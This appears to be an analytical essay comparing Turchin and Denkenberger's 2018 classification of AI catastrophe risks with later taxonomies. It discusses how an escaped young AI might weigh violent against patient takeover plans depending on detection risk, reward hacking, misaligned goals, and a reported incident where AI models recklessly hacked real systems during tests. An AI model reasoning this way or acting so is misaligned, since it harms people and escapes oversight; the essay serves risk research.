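Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the other risks are. Suppose they add up to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them completely. Waiting 30 years would then cost

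1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

A 30-year delay would make sense only if it reduced the danger from AI by more than about three percentage points. Natural disasters alone could not justify hurrying. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the chance of them causing extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 in a given year, or less than about 0.003% over 30 years.

The calculation favors AI because it assumes that nothing else would reduce the other risks. Vermeer's article in Scientific American recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, none of which requires a superintelligence. He also opposes shutting down AI development because people want its benefits, not because he thinks they need it to survive.

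### Young AI: weak and in a hurry

Turchin and Denkenberger expected a young AI to be more brutal than a superintelligence, because it would have only crude methods, such as provoking a war, and its owners or a rival might find it before it could think of a better plan.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the time pressure matters. Suppose the antibiotic AI has escaped and could take over in two ways. A violent plan takes a week and works 30% of the time. A gentler plan of earning money and influence takes a year and works 90% of the time. The AI also has to survive until its plan is complete.

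| Weekly chance that somebody destroys the AI | Success of the violent plan | Success of the gentler plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 6% |
| 1% | 30% | 53% |

The two plans are equally good when the weekly risk is about 2%. The same AI with the same goal could therefore be violent or patient, depending on how hard people were looking for it. A determined search might catch the AI in time, but a failed one could push it toward the violent plan. The table leaves out a third possibility, that the AI never rebels. An AI that works openly with its owners has much less reason to hurry.

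Time pressure would also make benevolent and hostile AIs hard to tell apart, since both would first need computers, money and protection. Suppose people think a newly escaped AI is equally likely to be benevolent or hostile. If a benevolent AI would copy itself to other computers 90% of the time and a hostile one 95% of the time, seeing it copy itself lowers the chance that it is benevolent only from 50% to 48.6%.

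Other behavior might reveal much more. A benevolent AI with any firm limits would not start a nuclear war to save itself, and it might ask for help. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that the two would act almost identically is strongest for an AI that cares only about results and believes that almost everything depends on its success.

### Harmless advice

Before it escapes, an AI can influence the world only through the people who talk to it. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the danger at this point was fairly low, but even an AI that could only give short answers might cause harm. For example, it could falsely predict a disaster and claim that only the AI could prevent it.

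Turchin and Denkenberger take a subtler example from Lem's nonfiction book *Summa Technologiae*. People ask a machine how to stop population growth. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a certain treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. The machine found this solution by searching through many possible ones, without any intent to hurt anyone.

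Checking each piece of advice separately would not reveal the problem. There are 4,950 pairs to check among 100 recommendations and 499,500 among 1,000, and larger groups would also need checking. People could reduce the danger by asking for less advice, or by requiring the machine to explain how each recommendation serves the goal. Requiring an explanation might have been enough in Lem's story, because toothpaste has no obvious connection to population.

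The story is more convincing as a warning about approving a plan one step at a time when nobody understands the whole than as a picture of a young AI. To plan such an effect, the AI would have to understand human biology and behavior far better than any person does, but a young AI is only slightly above human level. The people in the story also gave the AI a dangerous goal.

### Killing everyone too early

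Turchin and Denkenberger list three reasons an escaped AI might decide to kill everyone: people could no longer attack it, no other team could launch a rival, and the world would be easier to predict. They also suggest that a young AI might enslave people, because it would need workers until it had better machines.

An AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone while people still run the power stations and repair the computers, because it would soon stop working without them. Vermeer's team found that to cause extinction, an AI would have to make extinction its objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people. A young AI might be persuasive enough, but it would probably not have had time to build robots that could replace the whole human economy.

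Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry. It could have billions of years to carry out its plan, and could use part of the population against the rest. This is a good answer for a mature AI, but it doesn't apply to a young one, which has to hurry because it isn't yet in control. The collapse of civilization therefore seems more likely than extinction at the young stage, perhaps through a war that the AI starts and expects to survive.

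People who estimate the overall danger rarely divide it by stage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Vermeer mentions forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100, which often range from 0 to 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

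### Mature AI: indifference

Once an AI controls the Earth, it no longer has to fight for survival, but it may not care about people. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one that moves its work into space and leaves humanity mostly alone. It would probably keep a guard on Earth to stop anyone from building another AI or a space weapon. Life might go on much as it does now, so at first this would not be a global catastrophe by their definition.

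The AI's projects could endanger people later. It might build a Dyson sphere, a structure of solar collectors surrounding the Sun, and leave the Earth in the dark. If people tried to stop it, the AI might sterilize the planet. People would also have no AI of their own to help protect them from dangerous biotechnology, and if they couldn't leave the Earth, they couldn't build a good defense against asteroids.

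Turchin and Denkenberger suggest persuading the AI that our survival has some small value. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about us even slightly might leave a gap in its solar collectors. The planet's material is worth much more to it. The Earth has slightly more mass than Mercury, Venus and Mars combined, not around half as much as the classification says, so sparing it would mean giving up about half of the material in the rocky planets. An AI might therefore care enough about us to spare our sunlight but not our planet.

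Turchin and Denkenberger thought an AI was less likely to kill people for the atoms in their bodies than earlier writers had supposed, because keeping them alive might be useful for many reasons. But people could still die as a side effect if the AI took the Earth apart or covered its whole surface with solar panels.

### Misread benevolence

The smile maximizer is the best-known example of an AI that means well and gets it badly wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several others:

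| What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The AI gives enormous weight to a tiny chance of endless human suffering | It kills everyone now to prevent it |
| It changes its beliefs about the world | It starts to believe in an afterlife and kills people to send them to paradise |
| It misunderstands who counts as human | It includes extraterrestrials and destroys us to protect them |
| It learns our values from popular television | It builds a paradise based on *Game of Thrones* |
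| It ignores consciousness | It replaces people with computer copies that feel nothing |

For any of these to happen, the AI would have to misunderstand people and be too powerful for them to correct. The crude versions look less likely now that language models usually understand what people mean, though an AI that understands people may still not care about what they want.

Subtler mistakes are harder to rule out. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and then act on that. Turchin and Denkenberger worried that such an AI might end up acting on the few values all cultures share, which could include a taste for fighting, or on the values of one group. An AI might also protect every individual but destroy small groups and organizations, or keep people in something like a prison so that they never got hurt.

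Many of these outcomes are terrible but are not global catastrophes as Turchin and Denkenberger define them. Humanity would survive in a very safe prison, and the introduction to the classification excludes the distortion of human values. Unconscious copies fit the definition better, because humanity would be gone even if the world still looked busy and cheerful. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this risk was low, since many philosophers deny that something could behave exactly like a person and have no experiences.

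The grid also includes an "evil AI", which somebody deliberately builds to kill or torture people and which does exactly what its maker wanted. The maker would have to get it to the mature stage before anybody else's AI could stop it, so a lone hacker is less likely to succeed than a government.

Two benevolent AIs could also disagree about what is good. One might care only about people and the other about every living thing on Earth. Or one might respect people's freedom, while the other wanted to make everyone happy whether they agreed or not. Turchin and Denkenberger thought people would probably be fine under either AI in the first pair, but a war between the two could kill everyone. Such rivals might divide the world instead of fighting, for the reasons Fearon gave. That would be hardest for the AIs that disagree about freedom, because one of them objects to forced happiness anywhere.

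### AI halting

The last danger is that a mature AI stops working. By then it might run the power supply, medical implants, clouds of tiny robots and the defenses against other AIs, all of which could fail at once. Some machines might also keep operating without supervision, including military drones that could start a war.

Turchin and Denkenberger connect this danger with the halting problem. They say that we can't predict when an algorithm will stop before we run it, and that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Alan Turing proved a narrower result in the 1930s, that no single method can correctly determine for every possible program and input whether the program will eventually stop.

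The proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. We could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, either answer from the checker is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

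People can still predict what some programs will do. For example, a program that only prints one word will obviously stop, while one that only repeats the same step will run forever. Engineers can often prove such things about much more complicated programs, especially if they design the programs with the proof in mind.

The theorem also gives no probability that a program will stop. It applies to word processors as much as to superintelligence, and a word processor isn't likely to freeze just because no method can check every program. Arguing that a mature AI will probably halt would require evidence about how that kind of AI fails.

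Turchin and Denkenberger count an endless loop as a halt because the two look the same from outside. Turing's idea of halting doesn't quite fit their purpose, since a looping program has not halted in his sense. An AI that runs power stations should never halt in Turing's sense, but it does need to keep doing useful work.

His theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it gets no outside input and follows fixed rules, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, so a perfect check is possible in principle. It cannot be done in practice, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. This practical limit supports the paper's more modest claim that nobody could test a very complex AI completely.

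### Bugs and philosophical doubts

Turchin and Denkenberger describe technical faults that don't depend on Turing's theorem. A stray particle might change one bit in the AI's goal. A mistake by the first programmers might stay hidden for centuries, or the AI might introduce a new bug each time it rewrites itself. It might also find a way to increase its own reward without doing any work, as a rule in Lenat's program Eurisko did. Such an AI could lose interest in the outside world, or it could take over more and more computers to store a bigger score.

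A very large AI might also break up. Its subgoals could compete for resources until they behaved like rival programs. An order could take up to 100,000 years to cross an AI the size of the galaxy, so the center could do little about a revolt at the edge. Turchin and Denkenberger add that a message from a more advanced alien AI might infect such an AI like a virus.

These faults need not eventually be fatal, because an AI that learns from its mistakes might become more reliable. With a constant 0.1% chance of permanent failure each year, an AI would have an even chance of failing within about 690 years. If the yearly risk instead halved after every century, the total chance of failure would never rise above about 18%.

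Other halts would come from what Turchin and Denkenberger call "philosophical landmines", ideas that could make an AI stop, loop or become dangerous. Turchin's map had already included an AI that decides its goals are arbitrary. The 2018 list is longer:

- The AI discovers that its goals contradict each other.
- It can't prove that a future version of itself will be trustworthy.
- It concludes that an infinite universe contains infinite value whatever it does, so nothing it does matters.
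- It realizes that the universe will end, so it can never make people immortal.
- It suspects that it lives in a simulation and starts trying to please or escape from whoever runs it.
- It doubts that it exists, because it has no inner experiences.

Most of these ideas don't give the AI a reason to stop. If no goal is better than any other, stopping is no better than carrying on. If every action leaves the universe with the same infinite value, doing nothing does too. An AI that can't make people immortal could still help them live as long as possible. A chess program doesn't need a proof that winning is good, and a much more capable AI might pursue its goal in the same way.

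The danger is greater for an AI that can change its goals in response to an argument. People might want that ability because it would let the AI correct a mistake in its instructions, but it could also let the AI argue itself out of caring about anything. This scenario conflicts with Turchin and Denkenberger's view that an AI would normally protect its goals from change, since such an AI would have a reason to avoid or ignore these arguments.

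Turchin and Denkenberger thought a late-stage AI was unlikely to halt. A halt would be a global catastrophe only if people depended on one AI and had no other way to run essential services. Manual controls would help while people still remembered how to use them. A less centralized AI, designed more like the internet, could survive the failure of one part, but Turchin and Denkenberger thought it would be more likely to go to war with itself.

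## Later classifications, 2019 to 2026, and what the earlier papers added

Most classifications of AI disasters since 2018 sort them only by what causes them or who is responsible, and no longer by how advanced the AI is. Few have more than seven main groups, compared with the 80 cells of the 2018 grid.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They added a third group, structure, for harms that come from the situation in which people build and use AI.

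The 2018 Uber crash shows why the third group is useful. Turchin and Denkenberger blamed first the safety driver and then the software. But Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic braking. A structural explanation would cover why that risk seemed acceptable and whether pressure to keep up with other companies contributed.

One of the ten columns in the 2018 grid already covered interactions among many agents, including arms races. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put such problems on the same level as accidents and misuse.

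Two of the most prominent recent schemes group risks similarly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user wants the AI to do harm. A misaligned AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend, while an AI that makes a mistake doesn't know it is doing harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, has only malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both an unreliable chatbot and an AI that escapes human control as malfunctions.

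### Faults in training

Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control of AI in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), neither of which requires a sudden jump in its abilities. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes his scenarios alongside two older ones in which a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent.

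They also distinguished two faults. In outer misalignment, training rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the antibiotic company from earlier rewards its AI for every compound that passes a laboratory test. The AI may learn to make compounds that fool the test. In inner misalignment, training rewards the right thing, but the AI learns a different goal that also earned rewards, such as getting hold of more computers. The four stories then make a small grid of their own:

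| | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| One AI improves quickly | It takes over to maximize production, as its training rewarded it for doing | It takes over to pursue a goal that arose by accident in training |
| Many AIs improve gradually | Reported crime falls and wealth on paper rises, while people slowly lose control | Obedient AIs fail together in a crisis, and people can't regain control |

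When many AIs gradually pursue badly chosen goals, there is no single moment when people lose control. Burden and colleagues compare this to a world in which machines have replaced today's corporations and states but have much the same objectives. Humanity might survive, so this might not be a global catastrophe in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense.

Whether the fault was outer or inner misalignment probably makes little difference once a superintelligence has taken over, but it might matter before then. People are more likely to understand the goals of an outer-misaligned AI, so they may have a better chance of bargaining with it or threatening something it values.

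Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind sorted other people's threat models in a similar way in *Clarifying AI X-Risk* (2022). They asked what technical fault gives an AI the wrong goal, and whether the catastrophe then comes from one power-seeking AI or from the interaction of many systems. The 2018 grid has columns for AIs that are misaligned or have misunderstood human values, but it does little to explain how they got that way. Turchin and Denkenberger mostly treated goals as something programmers write down. This is a serious gap because the leading systems of 2026 acquire much of their behavior in training.

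### Responsibility and cause

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified harms to society by who is accountable for them. They used a decision tree modeled on the fault trees of safety engineering, and tried to choose questions whose answers would cover every case. It leads to six types:

1. Nobody is mainly responsible, because many systems or companies interact.
2. The effect is much bigger than the makers expected.
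3. The effect is worse than the makers expected.
4. The makers are indifferent to the harm.
5. Criminals turn the AI into a weapon.
6. States turn the AI into a weapon.

Their examples are less dramatic than most of Turchin and Denkenberger's. In a story of the second type, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the text leaks onto the internet. In one of the third type, an email assistant gets more approval when it makes its users nervous about offending their friends, so it gradually makes a large part of the population distrust one another.

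Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They also criticize Yampolskiy's grid for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. The 2018 grid partly avoids this problem because it has a column for many agents. But its ten columns list the causes that Turchin and Denkenberger thought of, so they aren't guaranteed to cover every case.

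Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They described these respectively as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes, and cited Yampolskiy for the division. His grid has almost the same four causes, but his examples of environmental causes include cosmic rays and signals from space. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside instead mean the competition that pushes companies and armies to take risks, a far more common cause.

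*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, covers only events that kill all or almost all people. It leaves out the collapse of civilization, which Turchin and Denkenberger included.

### Classifying the classifications

By 2024 there were enough lists of AI risks that people began to classify the lists. By March 2025, *The AI risk repository* contained 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, an average of about 25 each, close to the 26 entries in the 2018 grid. The total is large because the repository combines many lists, and many of the entries overlap.

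The repository's team made two schemes because they couldn't fit everything into one. Some lists had broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", and others had specific faults, such as bad training data. The first scheme classifies risks by whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The second sorts risks into seven domains, including misinformation, misuse and failures of AI systems. On average, the lists covered 8 of the 24 subdivisions of these domains, and none covered more than 19, so Turchin and Denkenberger's complaint that lists leave things out was still partly justified.

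*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks using seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from an AI's ability or its failure, and whether one agent or several cause it. One dimension has three possible values and the other six have two each, so there are 192 possible combinations. Chin uses the dimensions mainly to choose remedies, whereas Turchin liked to fill in the empty cells of a classification. For example, a company can respond to deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are, and to an accident by investigating why the system failed.

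Some of the labels are debatable. Chin describes the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning it falls mostly on those directly involved, but a biological weapon could kill millions of uninvolved people.

The table compares these schemes with the 2018 grid.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Nearest columns of the 2018 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, misuse or structure | Human error and bugs; human terror; interaction of agents |
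| Christiano | Gradual loss of control or sudden failure of many AIs | Interaction of agents; misaligned AI |
| Kenton and colleagues | Technical fault and path to catastrophe | Misaligned and wrongly aligned AI |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable and what they intended | The three human causes; interaction of agents |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Malicious use, races, organizations or rogue AI | Human terror; interaction of agents; human error; misaligned AI |
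| *The AI risk repository* | Who acts, with what intent and when; also seven domains | Most columns |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes or structure | Human terror; misaligned AI; bugs; interaction of agents |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Ways in which almost everyone could die | Entries in several columns that end in extinction |
| Chin | Seven dimensions | Most columns |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks | Human terror; bugs and misaligned AI; interaction of agents |

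None of the later schemes has a main heading for disasters that happen because there is no AI to prevent them. The omission is reasonable in a list of risks from AI, but a government considering a long delay in AI development still needs to think about these disasters.

### What happened to the stages

Turchin and Denkenberger claimed that a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to be careful with this claim, because the same risk can arise at very different stages. People might prevent the misuse of AGI for years and then fail when the technology, institutions or leaders change.

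Both claims could be true, since a disaster can be most likely at one stage and still possible at another. But the 2018 grid lists human terror only under narrow AI, so a reader could easily conclude that terrorists stop being a problem once AI reaches human level, even though they might then have much better tools.

Researchers also became less interested in levels of intelligence. Burden and colleagues describe a shift from "superintelligence", which they call vague, to "transformative AI", defined by its effects on the world. An AI could transform the economy without fitting neatly into any of the eight rows.

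However, the rows gave at least a rough idea of which dangers would come first, and that was lost with them. *The AI risk repository* records timing only relative to a system's deployment. An AI virus that someone could release today and a singleton that stops working in a century would both come after deployment, as do 62% of the risks in the database. The 2018 rows, despite their doubtful dates, would be more useful to someone deciding what to work on this year.

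### One accident in five schemes

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected the models to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

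Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt to hide what they did. The incidents came nowhere near a global catastrophe, but they are a good test for the schemes because both the people and the AI did something wrong.

| Scheme | Where the incidents could go | Remedy |
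|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human error | Stricter procedures for testers |
| | Misaligned AI | More safety research before the test |
| Critch and Russell | Bigger effect than expected | AI that predicts and avoids effects outside its task |
| | Indifference, if the company knew of the danger and carried on | Outside audits |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Organizational risk | A better safety culture and several layers of protection |
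| | Rogue AI | Research on controlling AI |
| *The AI risk repository* | Human cause, unintentional | None given, but similar risks to compare |
| | AI cause, intent unclear | None given, but similar risks to compare |
| Google DeepMind | Mistake | Ordinary safety engineering |
| | Misalignment | Better training and monitoring |

Anthropic's own verdict is the hardest to place in the 2018 grid. The column for misaligned AI has no entries before the treacherous turn, and this case wasn't a treacherous turn, because the models were carrying out the task the testers had given them and didn't hide what they were doing. Classifying the case as human error is easier, but it leaves out the behavior that Anthropic was most worried about.

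In Google DeepMind's scheme, how to classify the break-ins depends on what it means for an AI to do harm "knowingly". The models had good reason to think the targets weren't real, which makes the break-ins look like mistakes. But they also had evidence that the targets were real and didn't take it seriously enough. Criminal law has long placed recklessness between knowledge and innocent error, and a scheme for AI may need a similar category.

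The repository's question about intent is also hard to answer. A model that breaks into a computer does so on purpose, but it may not expect to harm a real company. The repository's coders record risks as the original source presents them, so they might make two entries, one for the faulty connection and one for the attack. The entries would record both causes, but not that the accident needed both.

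For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a company runs 1,000 tests, 1% of them have a faulty connection, and the model attacks a real system in 40% of those. The company can then expect four incidents. Halving either rate would reduce that to two, and halving both would reduce it to one.

The two remedies are equally good only in the laboratory. Outside it, customers often give AI agents internet access on purpose, so a more careful test setup doesn't protect anyone. A model that takes evidence about its surroundings seriously would be safer in both places, so the boxes that focus on the AI's behavior point to the more important long-term remedy, even if a person made the first mistake.

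There may also be a structural cause. In August 2026, after a similar accident at Anthropic, CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express followed in September with *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Similar accidents at three competitors within months are a reason to examine how the whole industry tests its models. Competition might have led all three to rush their tests, but the accidents alone don't show that, and the companies might simply have made the same kind of mistake.

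### Who cited the classification

Later authors often describe the same dangers as Turchin and Denkenberger, but they didn't necessarily get them from the 2018 paper. Critch and Russell, for example, use the flash crash of 2010 to show how automated systems can do harm together, as Turchin and Denkenberger had in their chapter on military AI. But Critch and Russell don't cite either of them, and the crash is the best-known example of its kind, so anyone writing on the subject might have chosen it.

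Chin cites the classification and fairly describes it and Yampolskiy's grid as attempts to organize catastrophic risks by dimension. But Chin's seven dimensions don't include the stage of AI, and Chin cites other works for the difference between one agent and many.

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review that narrowed 3,437 documents down to 1,105, lists the classification first among overviews of AI risk. There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Jehn and one of the eight other authors work at ALLFED, Denkenberger's organization. The review also used several methods to identify important documents, one of which was to count the references they shared with other documents. A survey with a long bibliography can score well on that measure even if few people cite it.

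Jehn and colleagues also found that Denkenberger and Baum had published the most documents in the field. However, they note that many of the most prolific authors work on food and resilience, as Denkenberger does. When they assessed impact by citations and a relevance score, they named Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković.

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) selected 86 documents from an initial 1,781. These include the classification and two papers by Turchin alone, one on when AI might become catastrophically dangerous and one on the risk of finding an alien AI. But none of the three is in their main reference list, and the passages they quote to support their categories come from other works. There is no sign that the classification shaped their taxonomy.

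The history by Burden and colleagues has 82 notes and doesn't cite Turchin, Denkenberger or Yampolskiy. It presents Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the main figures before the rise of deep learning, then covers Christiano, Drexler and others. At least in this account, the 2018 papers were not part of the main line of development.

Yampolskiy's smaller grid has had a clearer influence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite it for their four causes, and *The AI risk repository* used it as a starting point. It seems doubtful that Turchin influenced these later works indirectly. Yampolskiy had credited Turchin's 2015 map for several dangers, but the later works took Yampolskiy's division of causes, and the map sorted failures by the level of the AI.

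A citation count would hide these differences, because a paper that mentions the classification in half a sentence counts as much as one that builds on it.

### Six claims to novelty

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that their classification let them identify several new risks. The table covers the five ideas from the classification that most deserve attention, and the militarization drive from their other chapter.

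| Idea | Earlier source | Later schemes | Credit to Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses with early AI | Yampolskiy, 2012 | Common, usually under cyberattacks | Uuk and colleagues credit someone else |
| Young AI as a distinct danger | Parts in Bostrom and Turchin's map | No heading of its own | None found |
| Wars between AIs | Turchin's map, 2015 | Partly, under interaction of agents | None found |
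| AI halting | A Russian blog and Turchin's map | Only as dependence on AI | None found |
| Gradual replacement of people | Scott Alexander | Common | Critch and Russell don't cite them |
| Militarization drive | Parts in Omohundro and Lem | People arm AI, but AI doesn't arm itself | Maas and colleagues cite the chapter in a note |

Turchin and Denkenberger were early to treat software viruses as a possible cause of global catastrophe, but the idea is now common. Uuk and colleagues mention advanced software viruses that could disrupt digital systems around the world, and credit a 2023 paper by Anthony Aguirre.

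**Young AI** has a better claim to be new. *Superintelligence* had already described an AI that prepares in secret before it acts openly, but Bostrom's AI is by then far more intelligent than people, while Turchin and Denkenberger's is only slightly more intelligent than people and in a hurry.

One of Christiano's stories resembles that of a lone fugitive AI fighting for its life, but it involves many AIs already at work throughout society. Burden and colleagues explain that these AIs might take control before any intelligence explosion, while a war or natural disaster has left people vulnerable. They would need to be strong enough to stop people from regaining control, but not sophisticated enough to keep up appearances. Christiano's version looks more plausible in 2026, when companies run large numbers of AI agents.

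**Wars between AIs.** Later schemes more often deal with wars that people fight using AI, or with AIs that get in one another's way. Critch and Russell note that AIs serving different people could undo each other's work, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. This resembles, but is milder than, Turchin and Denkenberger's war between two benevolent AIs.

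Lists of AI risks still rarely include risks from interactions among AIs. In *The AI risk repository*, these make up 3% of the risks, and only 5% of the documents mention any of them. Turchin and Denkenberger were right that others had neglected the subject, though they weren't the first to raise it.

**Halting.** The later schemes have no category for a powerful AI that stops because it has met a philosophical problem. They do cover people's dependence on AI, which could make such a halt dangerous. Uuk and colleagues list heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors, dependence on a few providers, and platforms so widely used that one failure affects everyone.

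Critch and Russell add that people might have to shut the machines down themselves. They compare humanity to ants that live on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything but the tree's food. If an automated economy became harmful, even a well-organized shutdown might bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. The damage would be much like that from Turchin and Denkenberger's halt, but Critch and Russell's warning is more useful because it doesn't depend on an AI losing its reason to act.

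**Gradual replacement.** Critch and Russell's "production web" story adds several steps missing from Alexander's account. Managers first use AI to help run their companies, then let it take over their jobs. Fully automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Soon, companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can supply one another without human help.

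The story also answers an objection to Alexander's version, that the owners could spend their profits on feeding everyone. In the production web, even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them satisfied. By the time they find out, everyone depends on the companies, which are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down. The comparison makes the loss of control easier to believe, though oil companies still have human owners and customers whom governments can tax or prosecute.

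**Militarization.** Turchin and Denkenberger seem to have been the first to claim that almost any ambitious AI would seek weapons, though parts of the idea were older.

Later classifications have largely not addressed the idea that an AI might arm itself. Critch and Russell have two headings for weapons, but both concern people turning AI into a weapon. Uuk and colleagues describe warfare as a danger because AI could make existing weapons more effective or more likely to fail.
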